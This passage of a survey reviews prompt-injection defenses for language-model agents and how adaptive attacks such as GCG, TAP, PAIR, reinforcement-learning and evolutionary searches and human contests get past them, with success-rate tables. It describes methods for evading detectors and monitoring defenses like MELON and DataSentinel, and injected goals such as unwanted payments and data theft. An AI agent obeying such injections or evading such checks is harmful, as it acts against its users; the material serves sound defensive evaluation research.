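*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) changes both the input format and the model. Software puts the instruction and the data into separate parts of the input, divided by reserved tokens. It deletes any copies of these tokens from the data, and repeats the deletion until none are left, since removing one copy can join the pieces of another. The researchers train the model on ordinary pairs of requests and answers, and leave about half of them unchanged. In a quarter of the examples, they end the data with an instruction from another example. In the last quarter, they end it with a fake answer to the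 real request and then a new instruction, as though the first task were finished. The correct output is always the answer to the real request, so the model learns to ignore instructions in the data part.

The StruQ paper tested its defense on 208 text-processing tasks. In most tests, the attacker's goal was to make the model print a fixed word. With StruQ applied to two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, no hand-written attack succeeded in more than 2% of cases. The paper also tested two automated searches, TAP and GCG. In TAP, a language model writes injections and revises them based on the target's responses. It succeeded in 9% of cases on the defended Llama and 36% on the defended Mistral, compared with 97% and 100% without StruQ. GCG uses the model's gradients to pick tokens for a string that follows the injection. It still succeeded in 58% of cases on the defended Llama and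 56% on the defended Mistral.

Chen and colleagues also designed an attack that used near-copies of the reserved delimiters to get past the filter, but it succeeded in at most 1% of cases. The searches did find a weakness in the defense, which Chen and colleagues reported. They attributed it to the searches fitting each injection to the user's task, whereas the hand-written attacks in the training data used the same approach for every task. Of the injections that TAP produced against StruQ, 68% were closely related in meaning to the user's instruction.

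The next defense from this group changed what the model learns from each example. StruQ's training rewards the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one. An LLM can produce an enormous number of different answers, so making one more likely does little to make another particular one less likely. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore gave the model both. For an input x that contains an injection, let y_w be the answer to the user's request and y_l the answer to the injected one. Training minimizes

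−log σ( β·log[π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β·log[π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training began, σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls when the model makes y_w more likely or y_l less likely than it was at first. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the wrong answer fell to about −300, compared with −140 under StruQ.

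SecAlign resembles the adversarial training that Madry and colleagues developed for images, but it doesn't search for the worst attack during training. GCG takes more than 30 minutes per example, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Chen and colleagues instead prepared all the attacked examples in advance, using two simple kinds of hand-written attack. They did use searches for testing, and they ran them on the defended model rather than reusing attacks found on the undefended one. The goal was again to make the model print a fixed word. Hand-written attacks succeeded in 0% of cases. The strongest optimized attacks succeeded in 1% of cases on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% with StruQ and 89% and 97% with no defense.

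Agent tasks revealed a problem that these text tests had missed. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and the share of AgentDojo user tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training had always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's request, which follows a system prompt full of other instructions, and the model returned an empty response. SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore partly reflects how little the agent did.

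Meta SecAlign instead puts about half of the training injections at the beginning of the data and uses the original model's own answers as training targets. According to the paper's 2026 revision, the trained 70B model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's user tasks, and the fixed attacks succeeded in 1.9% of cases, down from 14.7% without the defense. On the 208-task collection that StruQ and SecAlign had used, hand-written attacks against the same model succeeded in 0.5% of cases and GCG in 47.1%. Chen and colleagues state that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

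### Detectors

A detector is usually a small classifier that labels each piece of text as harmless or as an injection before the text reaches the LLM. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, describe how Meta made Prompt Guard by training a small language model on a large collection of injection and jailbreak attacks. The security company Protect AI released a similar detector. Neither company published its training data.

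PIGuard is an open alternative that Li and Liu (2024) first published as *InjecGuard*. They trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. They particularly wanted to avoid false alarms caused by words common in attacks, such as "ignore". After a first round of training, they fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had another model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

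To measure false alarms, Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. They measured detection on injections from two existing benchmarks. Their results, in percent, include GPT-4o used as a detector:

| Detector | Injections caught | Ordinary text passed | Harmless text with attack words passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 97.1 | 26.8 | 0.9 |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 48.6 | 86.2 | 56.6 |
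| PIGuard | 77.4 | 85.7 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 90.8 | 86.7 |

Prompt Guard caught nearly every injection but also flagged most of the harmless text. A tester who replayed only attacks would have ranked it first. A detector's miss rate also differs from the attack success rate (ASR), because the LLM may ignore an injection that the detector lets through. If the system discards everything the detector flags, the miss rate is the highest ASR those particular texts can reach.

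These are all results on existing attacks. Jia and colleagues criticize most work on detectors, including Prompt Guard, for largely ignoring attackers who adapt.

### Hidden checks

Known-answer detection uses an LLM's vulnerability to injected instructions to detect them. The defender tells a separate LLM to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, which is the untrusted document. If the reply doesn't contain the key, something in the document has probably diverted the model from its task, and the defender treats the document as contaminated. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved this check by training the detecting model to be more vulnerable to injected instructions, which makes the check more sensitive.

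They wrote the training as a game between a detector g and an attacker. Let k be the key, f the application's own LLM, y_e the output the attacker wants, x_c a contaminated document and x_t a clean one. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the desired text. Leaving out the fixed instructions in each prompt, training looks for

min over g of { average of max over x_c of [ −ℓ(k, g(x_c)) − α·ℓ(y_e, f(x_c)) ] + β·average of ℓ(k, g(x_t)) },

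where α and β are weights. The attacker chooses a document that leads the detector to repeat the key and the application to do the attacker's task. The detector then learns to lose the key on such documents and to keep it on clean ones. Solving the inner problem for every pair of tasks would take too long. The researchers therefore search for a single connecting string that all the attacks share, and acknowledge that this may make the simulated attacker weaker.

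Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 contaminated documents, made with nine existing attacks on seven kinds of text task, such as spam detection and summarization. DataSentinel flagged almost no clean documents and missed at most 7% of the contaminated ones. The researchers also ran three adaptive attacks that assumed full access to everything except the key, and report that the detector still worked well as long as the attacker's task differed from the user's. The paper acknowledges that DataSentinel was less effective when the two tasks were the same. In that case, the attacker doesn't need to inject any instruction. In spam detection, for instance, the attacker only has to change the message so that the model labels it as harmless.

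*MELON* (2025) describes a defense that runs the agent a second time on the same tool outputs, but with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. Legitimate actions should depend on the user's request, so they should normally disappear from the second run, while actions caused by an injection should remain. The defense stores the second run's tool calls and raises an alarm if any call in the real run is sufficiently similar to a stored one. It compares each call with all the stored ones, so it can find a match even if the two runs make the call at different steps. He and colleagues list MELON, along with PIGuard and Meta SecAlign, among the strongest defenses against AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

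### Attacks found on the undefended model

Three of the nine existing attacks in the DataSentinel tests were optimized with full access to the application's LLM. The optimization didn't involve the detector, so these were transferred attacks with respect to the detector. Testers often reuse attacks this way because they can try the texts from one compute-intensive search against any number of defenses.

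In the PAIR attack, one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target model gives a forbidden answer. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, took attacks generated by PAIR and GCG, applied two defenses to them, and reported how far their success rate fell compared with the undefended model. The defenses were SmoothLLM, which makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses, and a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable.

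These tests concern jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get something the model should refuse. An agent under prompt injection, by contrast, should still complete the user's task. Replay has the same problem in both settings.

Suppose a search finds jailbreaks for 90 of 100 forbidden requests on the undefended model, and only 5 of them still work once a filter is on. The success rate drops from 90% to 5%, which shows that the filter stops 85 of those texts. But the search ran without the filter, so it did not select for texts that would pass it. GCG tends to produce unreadable strings, which perplexity filters are designed to catch, while PAIR produces ordinary sentences. The measured drop therefore depends heavily on which search produced the texts. A search that stops at its first success also tends to keep attacks that barely work on the undefended model, and a small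 disturbance such as SmoothLLM's random changes may break them.

Robey reports that PAIR finds a successful jailbreak in 34 seconds on average, for about three cents. A tester could therefore afford to run it again against every defended system instead of replaying old jailbreaks, even if SmoothLLM's extra copies of each prompt multiplied the cost several times.

### Why fixed attack sets became usual

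Other searches need much more computation. Nasr and colleagues calculate GCG's usual budget as 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to find one string of 20 tokens. At more than 30 minutes per example, the 208 tasks in the StruQ and SecAlign tests would take over 100 hours if they ran one after another. A fixed set of attack texts needs only one run per text. Even recent studies that use adaptive attacks limit how many they run. He and colleagues ran fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases but adaptive ones on only 40, because of the cost.

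The slow searches also did not work very well. Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on LLMs as hard to tune and often worse than skilled people, who are expensive to hire. Without a search as dependable as the gradient methods used to attack image models, many researchers reused published attack texts or ran a generic search with a small budget.

Fixed sets of attacks also make defenses easier to compare. SecAlign's tests used the same 208 tasks and the same injected goal as StruQ's, so readers could see directly how much the new training method improved on the old one. Researchers have a further reason to use fixed attacks on closed models, since outsiders can't compute those models' gradients. When Chen and colleagues compared SecAlign with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to give instructions from tools a lower priority, they could not run GCG on OpenAI's model, so they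 used a hand-written attack. It succeeded in 1% of cases on GPT-4o mini and in none on the SecAlign models. A fixed attack is also easy to repeat exactly, whereas two runs of a search may find different attacks.

The disadvantage is that a narrow test spreads along with its results. Jia and colleagues object that the evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign relied mainly on one injected request, to print a fixed word, and that a model could resist this request but follow others. The criticism is fair about the attacker's goals, but both papers varied the attack methods considerably.

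### How a defense can fit its test

If 95 of the 100 injections in a benchmark tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, a filter that deletes every sentence containing the word "ignore" would probably stop nearly all of those 95, so the measured ASR could not be much higher than 5%. But the filter does not detect the attacker's goal, so it would let through a polite request to send money to a new account and delete a colleague's advice to ignore a faulty invoice.

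Real detectors have learned rules similar to this one. Li and Liu examined which words Protect AI's detector gave weight to in a harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code. It focused on "ignore" and labeled the question an injection. They also took an early version of PIGuard and applied a standard method for reducing such shortcuts. It then let through 86.7% of harmless sentences containing attack words, up from 64.3%, but caught 65.5% of injections, down from 76.0%. Some of its earlier success on the benchmarks had probably come from the words themselves, though the method may also have damaged the detector in other ways. Their own retraining avoided this loss, so a detector can rely less on single words without catching fewer attacks.

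Wording alone can't show whether an instruction is an attack. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is an ordinary instruction if the user types it but an attack if it arrives in an email. A classifier that sees only the text has to rely on clues such as tone, format and stock phrases, all of which an attacker can change.

A defense can also overfit through the examples in its prompt. When Hines and colleagues added a few demonstrations of how to treat an injection, ASR on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 5%. They distrusted this result because the demonstrations and the test documents both reflected what they already knew about attacks, so the low rate might only reflect the similarity between the two.

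A trained model can learn to rely on cues other than wording, such as position. Models trained with SecAlign, for example, tend to ignore the last instruction. SecAlign's main tests placed the injection at the end of the data, as its training examples did. Chen and colleagues had a sound reason for choosing that position, since it gave the attacker the best chance. But a model will pass such a test whether it recognizes untrusted text or just ignores the last instruction.

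Keeping the training and test texts separate helps only partly. StruQ and SecAlign did this carefully, and both defenses stopped several kinds of hand-written attack that were absent from their training, so they had learned more than a list of phrases. Optimized attacks still did far better than hand-written ones against StruQ and Meta SecAlign, perhaps because the hand-written attacks were more alike than their names suggest.

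He and colleagues extend the criticism to all four families, arguing that each defense checks whether text resembles or behaves like a known injection, when it should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. This describes the detectors well but is less fair to MELON, which examines actions and tests whether they depend on the user's request. Even so, MELON's test is indirect, since an action that disappears when the request is hidden may still be one the user never wanted.

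## The same defenses tested by attackers who adapt, 2025 to 2026

From January 2025 on, several groups tested these defenses, and the models behind them, with attacks designed for each system. Attack success rates usually rose steeply, in some tests from almost zero to nearly 100%. But the attacks were seldom the only thing that changed. Many re-tests also allowed more attempts, gave the attacker better access or used different test cases, and each of these affects the size of the rise.

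### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, January 2025

CAISI tested an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in October 2024. The agent relied on the model's own resistance, which was much better than the previous version's against previously tested attacks. CAISI then organized a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The red teamers developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. AgentDojo's strongest attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new attack in 81%.

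The red teamers had set those tasks aside, so the 81% can't come from attacks that fitted only the tasks they had practiced on. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, where nobody had tuned them. In this last step, CAISI replayed finished attacks without revising them. These attacks did far better than AgentDojo's because people had developed them against this model. A fixed list of attacks can therefore be a demanding test of the system it was developed against, at least until that system changes.

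CAISI also added injection tasks with more serious consequences, such as downloading and running a malicious program or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Success rates varied widely between tasks. Attacks often succeeded at running the malicious program, for example, but rarely at stealing files in bulk. An average over such different tasks therefore gives little information about the likely damage.

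### Eight defenses attacked with full access

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, giving the attacker white-box access to the agent, the defense and all the prompts. The defenses were Protect AI's detector, an LLM acting as a detector, a perplexity filter, a warning in the prompt, delimiters, prompt sandwiching, paraphrasing of the untrusted text, and fine-tuning on examples of resisted attacks. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's response carries the attacker's instruction. Half of the cases aimed at direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and half at stealing data. They tested two agents, one running on Vicuna-7B and the other on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They tested only six of the defenses on the Llama agent because its input format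 already separated tool responses from the rest.

For each case, the researchers searched for a string of tokens to place next to the attacker's instruction. Against a detector, the search minimized a weighted sum of two losses, one that fell as the agent became more likely to call the attacker's tool and one that fell as the detector became more likely to classify the text as harmless. Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea in 2017 against detectors of altered images. Protect AI's detector flagged 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

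The adapted attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defense on both agents. Plain injections had succeeded in 56% of cases on the undefended Vicuna agent, in as few as 12% when it had a defense, and in 9% on the undefended Llama agent. The plain injections contained no optimized string, so the comparison combines the effect of optimizing a string with the effect of adapting it to the defense. This is why the adapted attacks could exceed the 9% rate on the Llama agent even though the defenses did not make it easier to attack.

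Zhan and colleagues optimized attack strings against an undefended agent, replayed them against two defenses, and compared them with strings optimized to get past each defense. Against the perplexity filter, the replayed strings succeeded in 24% of cases on Vicuna and 22% on Llama, while the adapted strings succeeded in 76% and 61%. Against paraphrasing, the replayed strings succeeded in 53% and 8%, and the adapted strings in 79% and 54%. The model and the cases stayed the same within each comparison, and the search methods were closely related, so most of the difference comes from whether the search took the defense into account. The researchers also tested the strings made for each defense against all the others, and most strings worked best against the defense they were made for.

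The attack was limited because its search targeted only the agent's first action after reading the string, whereas stealing data took two steps, fetching it and then sending it out. On Vicuna, adaptation raised the average success rate across the defenses from 48% to 90% at the first step, but only from 64% to 75% at the second. The researchers did not measure how much each defense interfered with ordinary use, so their results are not a ranking of the defenses.

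### StruQ, SecAlign and two detectors

In May 2025, Jia and colleagues re-tested StruQ and SecAlign on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defenses' designers had released. They drew injected tasks from two collections rather than using a single injected request. One collection had seven text tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, and the other had multiple-choice questions. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the injected task. A partly correct summary earns part of a point, so the score is not quite an ASR.

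They ran a hand-written attack and GCG, each in a standard version and in one adapted to the defenses. The adapted versions imitated the way StruQ and SecAlign mark where an instruction begins. On the seven text tasks, the average scores were these:

| Model | Hand-written, standard | Hand-written, adapted | GCG, standard | GCG, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
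| StruQ | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Jia and colleagues call the standard versions existing attacks, but both GCG columns involve feedback because GCG searches on the defended model itself. The adapted columns add knowledge of the defense. Without feedback, that knowledge helped little. The adapted hand-written attack did slightly better than the standard one against StruQ and slightly worse against SecAlign, perhaps because it was about twice as long and harder for the model to follow. Standard GCG, which uses feedback but no knowledge of the defense, did much more damage than the adapted hand-written attack, and adding that knowledge nearly doubled GCG's score against SecAlign. The comparison between the two methods is rough because GCG ran on only 50 cases and the hand-written attacks on 4,900.

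Changing the injected request may have mattered as much as adapting the attack. In SecAlign's own tests, where the attacker wanted a fixed word, the strongest optimized attacks had an ASR of 8% on the same base model. With the changed requests, standard GCG scored 0.24 on the text tasks and 0.72 on the multiple-choice questions. The contrast was larger for GPT-4o mini, where the hand-written attack in SecAlign's tests succeeded in 1% of cases and the standard hand-written attack of Jia and colleagues scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two collections.

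The re-test also found that the defenses made the model perform worse even without an attack. Its average score on the seven text tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. The designers had missed this drop because they compared their models' answers with those of a much weaker model.

Of the two detectors in the study, Prompt Guard again raised far too many false alarms, flagging 89% of the clean texts in the first collection. Attention Tracker, which checks whether a model's attention shifts from the intended instruction to an injected one, did much better there, raising no false alarms and catching every standard injection. When Jia and colleagues searched for injections that would both evade it and steer the model, it missed 66% of them, and 96% when the search could also reword the injected instruction. On the multiple-choice questions, it missed 69% of the standard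 injections and all of the adapted ones.

### Twelve defenses, October 2025

In the largest of these re-tests, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses. Ten protect against prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks. RPO adds optimized protective text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers changes the model through training.

All of the attacks follow the usual adaptive loop of proposing, scoring and revising texts. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

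- gradient search, which they used only against RPO;
- reinforcement learning, in which the attacker is a language model whose weights change as it learns which attempts score well;
- evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the best candidates so far, with up to 800 queries per case;
- a contest in which people wrote the attacks.

The researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to succeed against each defense, so the results don't compare the methods fairly. They left out defenses that lock the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of the injections they chose could not succeed against those defenses.

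The reinforcement learning attacker received a description of each defense's method from the paper that introduced it. It made the StruQ model print the attacker's phrase in every case tried. Against DataSentinel, it got the model to perform a different task from the one the user had set. The model's accuracy on that task was over 80%, about the same as without the defense, and the detector never stopped the attack. On jailbreak requests, the attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Gradient search succeeded in 96% of cases against RPO.

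The DataSentinel run also shows that a defense can look robust when the attacker's training budget is too small. The attacker's early proposals were simple texts that all failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked, and it then improved very quickly. Automated scores can also make a defense look weaker than it is. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating text, which revealed little about the defense, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

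They ran the evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo cases from the office, Slack and travel environments. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in about 2% of cases. The search succeeded in 96%. In their own measurement with one fixed attack, Nasr and colleagues found 5%. They also combined seven other defenses with several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. One of the seven was Model Armor, a commercial detector from Google. The table gives ASR in percent, and utility as the percentage of AgentDojo's user tasks that the agent completed:

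| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 39 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 | 94 | 72 | 0 | 75 |
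| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 59 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 58 | 0 | 71 |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but the search succeeded in 71% and 89% of cases, respectively. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defense, so it could not show whether any defense helped. The fixed attack did expose some weaknesses. It succeeded in 28% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting. The 1% that Nasr and colleagues quote for Spotlighting matches their result for Meta SecAlign, a model that was itself trained to resist prompt injection.

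The search also raised ASR on the undefended models, from 30% to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0% to 75% on GPT-5 Mini. Much of the rise for the defended systems therefore reflects a stronger attack on the underlying model. A defense's contribution is the difference between its ASR and that of the undefended model under the same search. By that measure, PIGuard helped most on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it lowered ASR by 29 percentage points. It also reduced utility from 74% to 39%, so the agent failed at many tasks it could otherwise do.

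Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses do not make a model more robust. This fits their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting. The choice of 80 cases alone would rarely produce a difference that large. But the researchers ran the search only once per case and report high variance between runs, so a second run might have reduced the difference.

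Some defenses also slowed the attacker down. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defense and 46 with PIGuard, counting only cases in which the search succeeded. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median from 58 to 110. The extra queries matter little to an attacker who can practice on a copy of the system, but they raise the chance of discovery for one who has to send every attempt to the real target. The search also had an advantage over many real attackers because it received each detector's verdict and confidence score. With this information, the attacks also got past combinations of guardrails.

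### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for the human contest, which attracted more than 500 participants. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. They still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

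People and the evolutionary search both attacked 29 of the scenarios, each of which combined a task, a defense and a model. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors people, because it matches as many as several hundred independent attackers against a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. As a group, people still found weaknesses that this search missed, though automated attackers later outdid people in some tests.

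The contest's success rates per submission are easy to misread. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense, and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard. The detector probably did not help the attackers. Different people may have entered the two challenges. Shorter injections also scored more points, so participants who had already won had a reason to submit many more versions of the same attack. In another scenario, MELON cut the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 5.8% to a figure that rounds to 0.0%, but participants still defeated every challenge in the contest.

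### Knowledge, feedback and repetition

The MELON tests separate the effect of knowing the defense from an adaptive attacker's other advantages, which are feedback and repeated attempts. On Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against MELON in 23% of cases. The evolutionary search succeeded in 76% with no information about the defense, because it happened to find injections that worked in the agent's real run but not in MELON's second run. When given full details of how MELON works, the search targeted such injections and succeeded in 95%. Without MELON, it succeeded in 100%.

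Knowing the defense raised the attack success rate by 19 percentage points and removed most of MELON's remaining protection. The larger increase, from 23% to 76%, came when the attacker had both feedback and hundreds of attempts. Because the attacker already had feedback, the 19 points don't show how much knowledge helps in general. An attacker who knows the defense but can't query it may gain much less, as the adapted hand-written attacks on StruQ and SecAlign suggest.

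*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated attempts. Language models attacked other language models in scenarios where the target writes an answer or makes a decision, and ordinary code checked the output for a violation. In a controlled comparison on three scenarios, every attacker had up to 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's responses won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that could not see them won 0 of 36. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, although with only 36 contests, the true success rate without this history could still be as high as about 10%.

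Repetition alone did help in CAISI's experiment, where 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. This is compatible with the result in *Adaptive Adversaries*, because repetition helps attacks that already work some of the time, and those that hardly ever work need revision. CAISI's attacks already worked more than half the time. In the 945 contests of the other paper's main experiment, attackers succeeded in the first round 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the target model, and within 15 rounds 7.9% to 16.8% of the time.

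Jain and colleagues also replayed the full sequence of inputs from 62 winning contests against the same target models. Only 67.2% of the replays succeeded, so luck probably contributed to some of the original wins. The value of feedback may also depend on whether the target retains earlier attempts. In another comparison, the attackers won 57.4% of contests when the target started afresh each time and 31.5% when it had access to the earlier attempts.

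### Seven defenses on small models, June 2026

He and colleagues repeated the comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks with more kinds of automated attacker. They ran five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones on AgentDojo, and for each defense they took the highest ASR that any single attack reached. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average of these highest figures over seven defenses rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding rise was 11.5 percentage points. These are the Qwen results in percent:

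| Defense | Highest ASR, fixed attacks | Highest ASR, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7 | 52.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| Prompt Guard | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6 | 50.0 |
| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| Meta SecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 |

The two columns come from different sets of cases, 420 for the fixed attacks and 40 for the adaptive ones (ten from each environment). He and colleagues chose the 40 because simple fixed attacks had already succeeded on them when the model had no defense. This was reasonable, because a case in which the agent never follows the injection can't be used to test a defense. But it makes the adaptive figures higher, by an unknown amount, than they would be on a random sample. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have made the two columns directly comparable.

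Even with no defense, the model's highest ASR rose by 11.3 points, through some mixture of easier cases and stronger attacks. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose by less, so these figures are no evidence that the adaptive attacks found a special weakness in either. PIGuard rose by 44 points, and Prompt Guard, MELON and Meta SecAlign by 20 to 26 points each. These larger increases are harder to attribute to the choice of cases, though with 40 cases, each successful attack adds 2.5 points to the ASR.

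Several of these figures are far below those of Nasr and colleagues, who reached 96% against Meta SecAlign. The study by He and colleagues used a version of the same evolutionary search, but with 200 queries per case instead of 800 and on a much smaller model. That model may have failed at the attacker's tasks more often.

The same study introduced a new defense, RETA, which trains the agent to reason about whether each action follows from the user's request. Its highest ASR under the six adaptive attacks was 7.5% on Qwen3-4B, or 3 of the 40 cases. That is much better than the other seven defenses, and the test was stronger than most designers run. But with only 40 cases, the true rate for these attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. RETA's designers also did the testing themselves.

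### Injections from real websites

Injections found on the open web are another source of fixed attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rebuilt the surrounding pages to remove private information but kept the text of each injection unchanged. They tried the injections on several agents. When an injection failed, an automated attacker used the agent's response to revise its wording, formatting or position, and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of attempts.

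The unchanged injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. After revision, they succeeded on 78.79% of tasks on average across the agents, and on 95.41% for the agent with the highest rate. Every test started from the original injection, so the choice of tasks can't explain this increase, though it might explain the difference in He and colleagues' comparison. Part of the increase may still come from having more attempts. The low rate for unchanged injections is a useful estimate of how often injections succeed when they weren't written to target these agents, but not of how often targeted ones would.

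### Why the gaps do not give a correction factor

Adapting an attack to a defense does not always raise its success rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of Progent, a defense that enforces rules on the agent's tool calls. A standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. A hand-written attack adapted to Progent succeeded in 2.6%. A low success rate for one adapted attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better attack may exist.

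*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defense, also gave a lower ASR than a fixed attack for some combinations. Most of these involved weak defenses that already failed against blunt, well-known injections. The benchmark's rules also forbid the search from submitting a known attack unchanged, which a real attacker could do.

The table compares the main results. Unless otherwise noted, the first column of results covers fixed attacks and attacks made without the defense.

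| Test | Target | What the adaptive attacker had | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Practice on the same model | 11% | 81% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Perplexity filter, Vicuna-7B | Full access | 24% | 76% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Paraphrasing, Llama 3 8B | Full access | 8% | 54% |
| Jia and colleagues | SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | Gradients and knowledge of the defense | 0.24 (score under standard GCG) | 0.46 (score) |
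| Nasr and colleagues | Meta SecAlign 70B | Up to 800 queries | 5% (designers: 2%) | 96% |
| Nasr and colleagues | PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 800 queries and the detector's score | 0% | 71% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MELON, Llama 3.3 70B | Up to 800 queries and knowledge of the defense | 23% | 95% |
| He and colleagues | Seven defenses, Qwen3-4B | Queries, on cases chosen as vulnerable | 21.7% | 41.8% |
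| Chen and colleagues, *BrowseSafe++* | Several browser agents | Repeated attempts with feedback | A few percent | 78.79% |
| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* | Progent | One hand-written attack | 4.2% | 2.6% |

These gaps can't be averaged to correct other defenses' published scores. Meta SecAlign's ASR rose about 19-fold, and multiplying Spotlighting's 28% on Gemini 2.5 Pro by the same factor would give more than 500%. No ratio can be computed when the ASR under fixed attacks is zero. Adding percentage points also fails, because a system that starts at 30% can't rise by more than 70 points. Adding Meta SecAlign's 91 points to Progent's 4.2% would predict about 95%, but the adapted attack achieved 2.6%.

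The rows also measure different things. SecAlign's figures score how well the model did the injected task, and the *BrowseSafe++* result allows many attempts per task, while the original injection had only one. The attackers ranged from people writing text by hand to programs with access to the model's gradients. Researchers chose which defenses to attack, with which methods and for how long, and they were not trying to obtain a representative sample. An average of the rows would depend heavily on those choices.

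A correction factor would fail to predict adaptive scores from fixed ones, even within a single study. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack of Nasr and colleagues scored 0% with every defense and with none, while their adaptive search scored from 47% to 81%. No formula based on the fixed score alone could reproduce that spread. In He and colleagues' results, fixed attacks scored lower against PIGuard than against prompt sandwiching (5.7% and 25.5%), but adaptive attacks scored higher against PIGuard (50.0% and 27.5%). A formula that simply scales every score upward could not reproduce this reversal.

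## How well attacks carry over between models, 2025 to 2026

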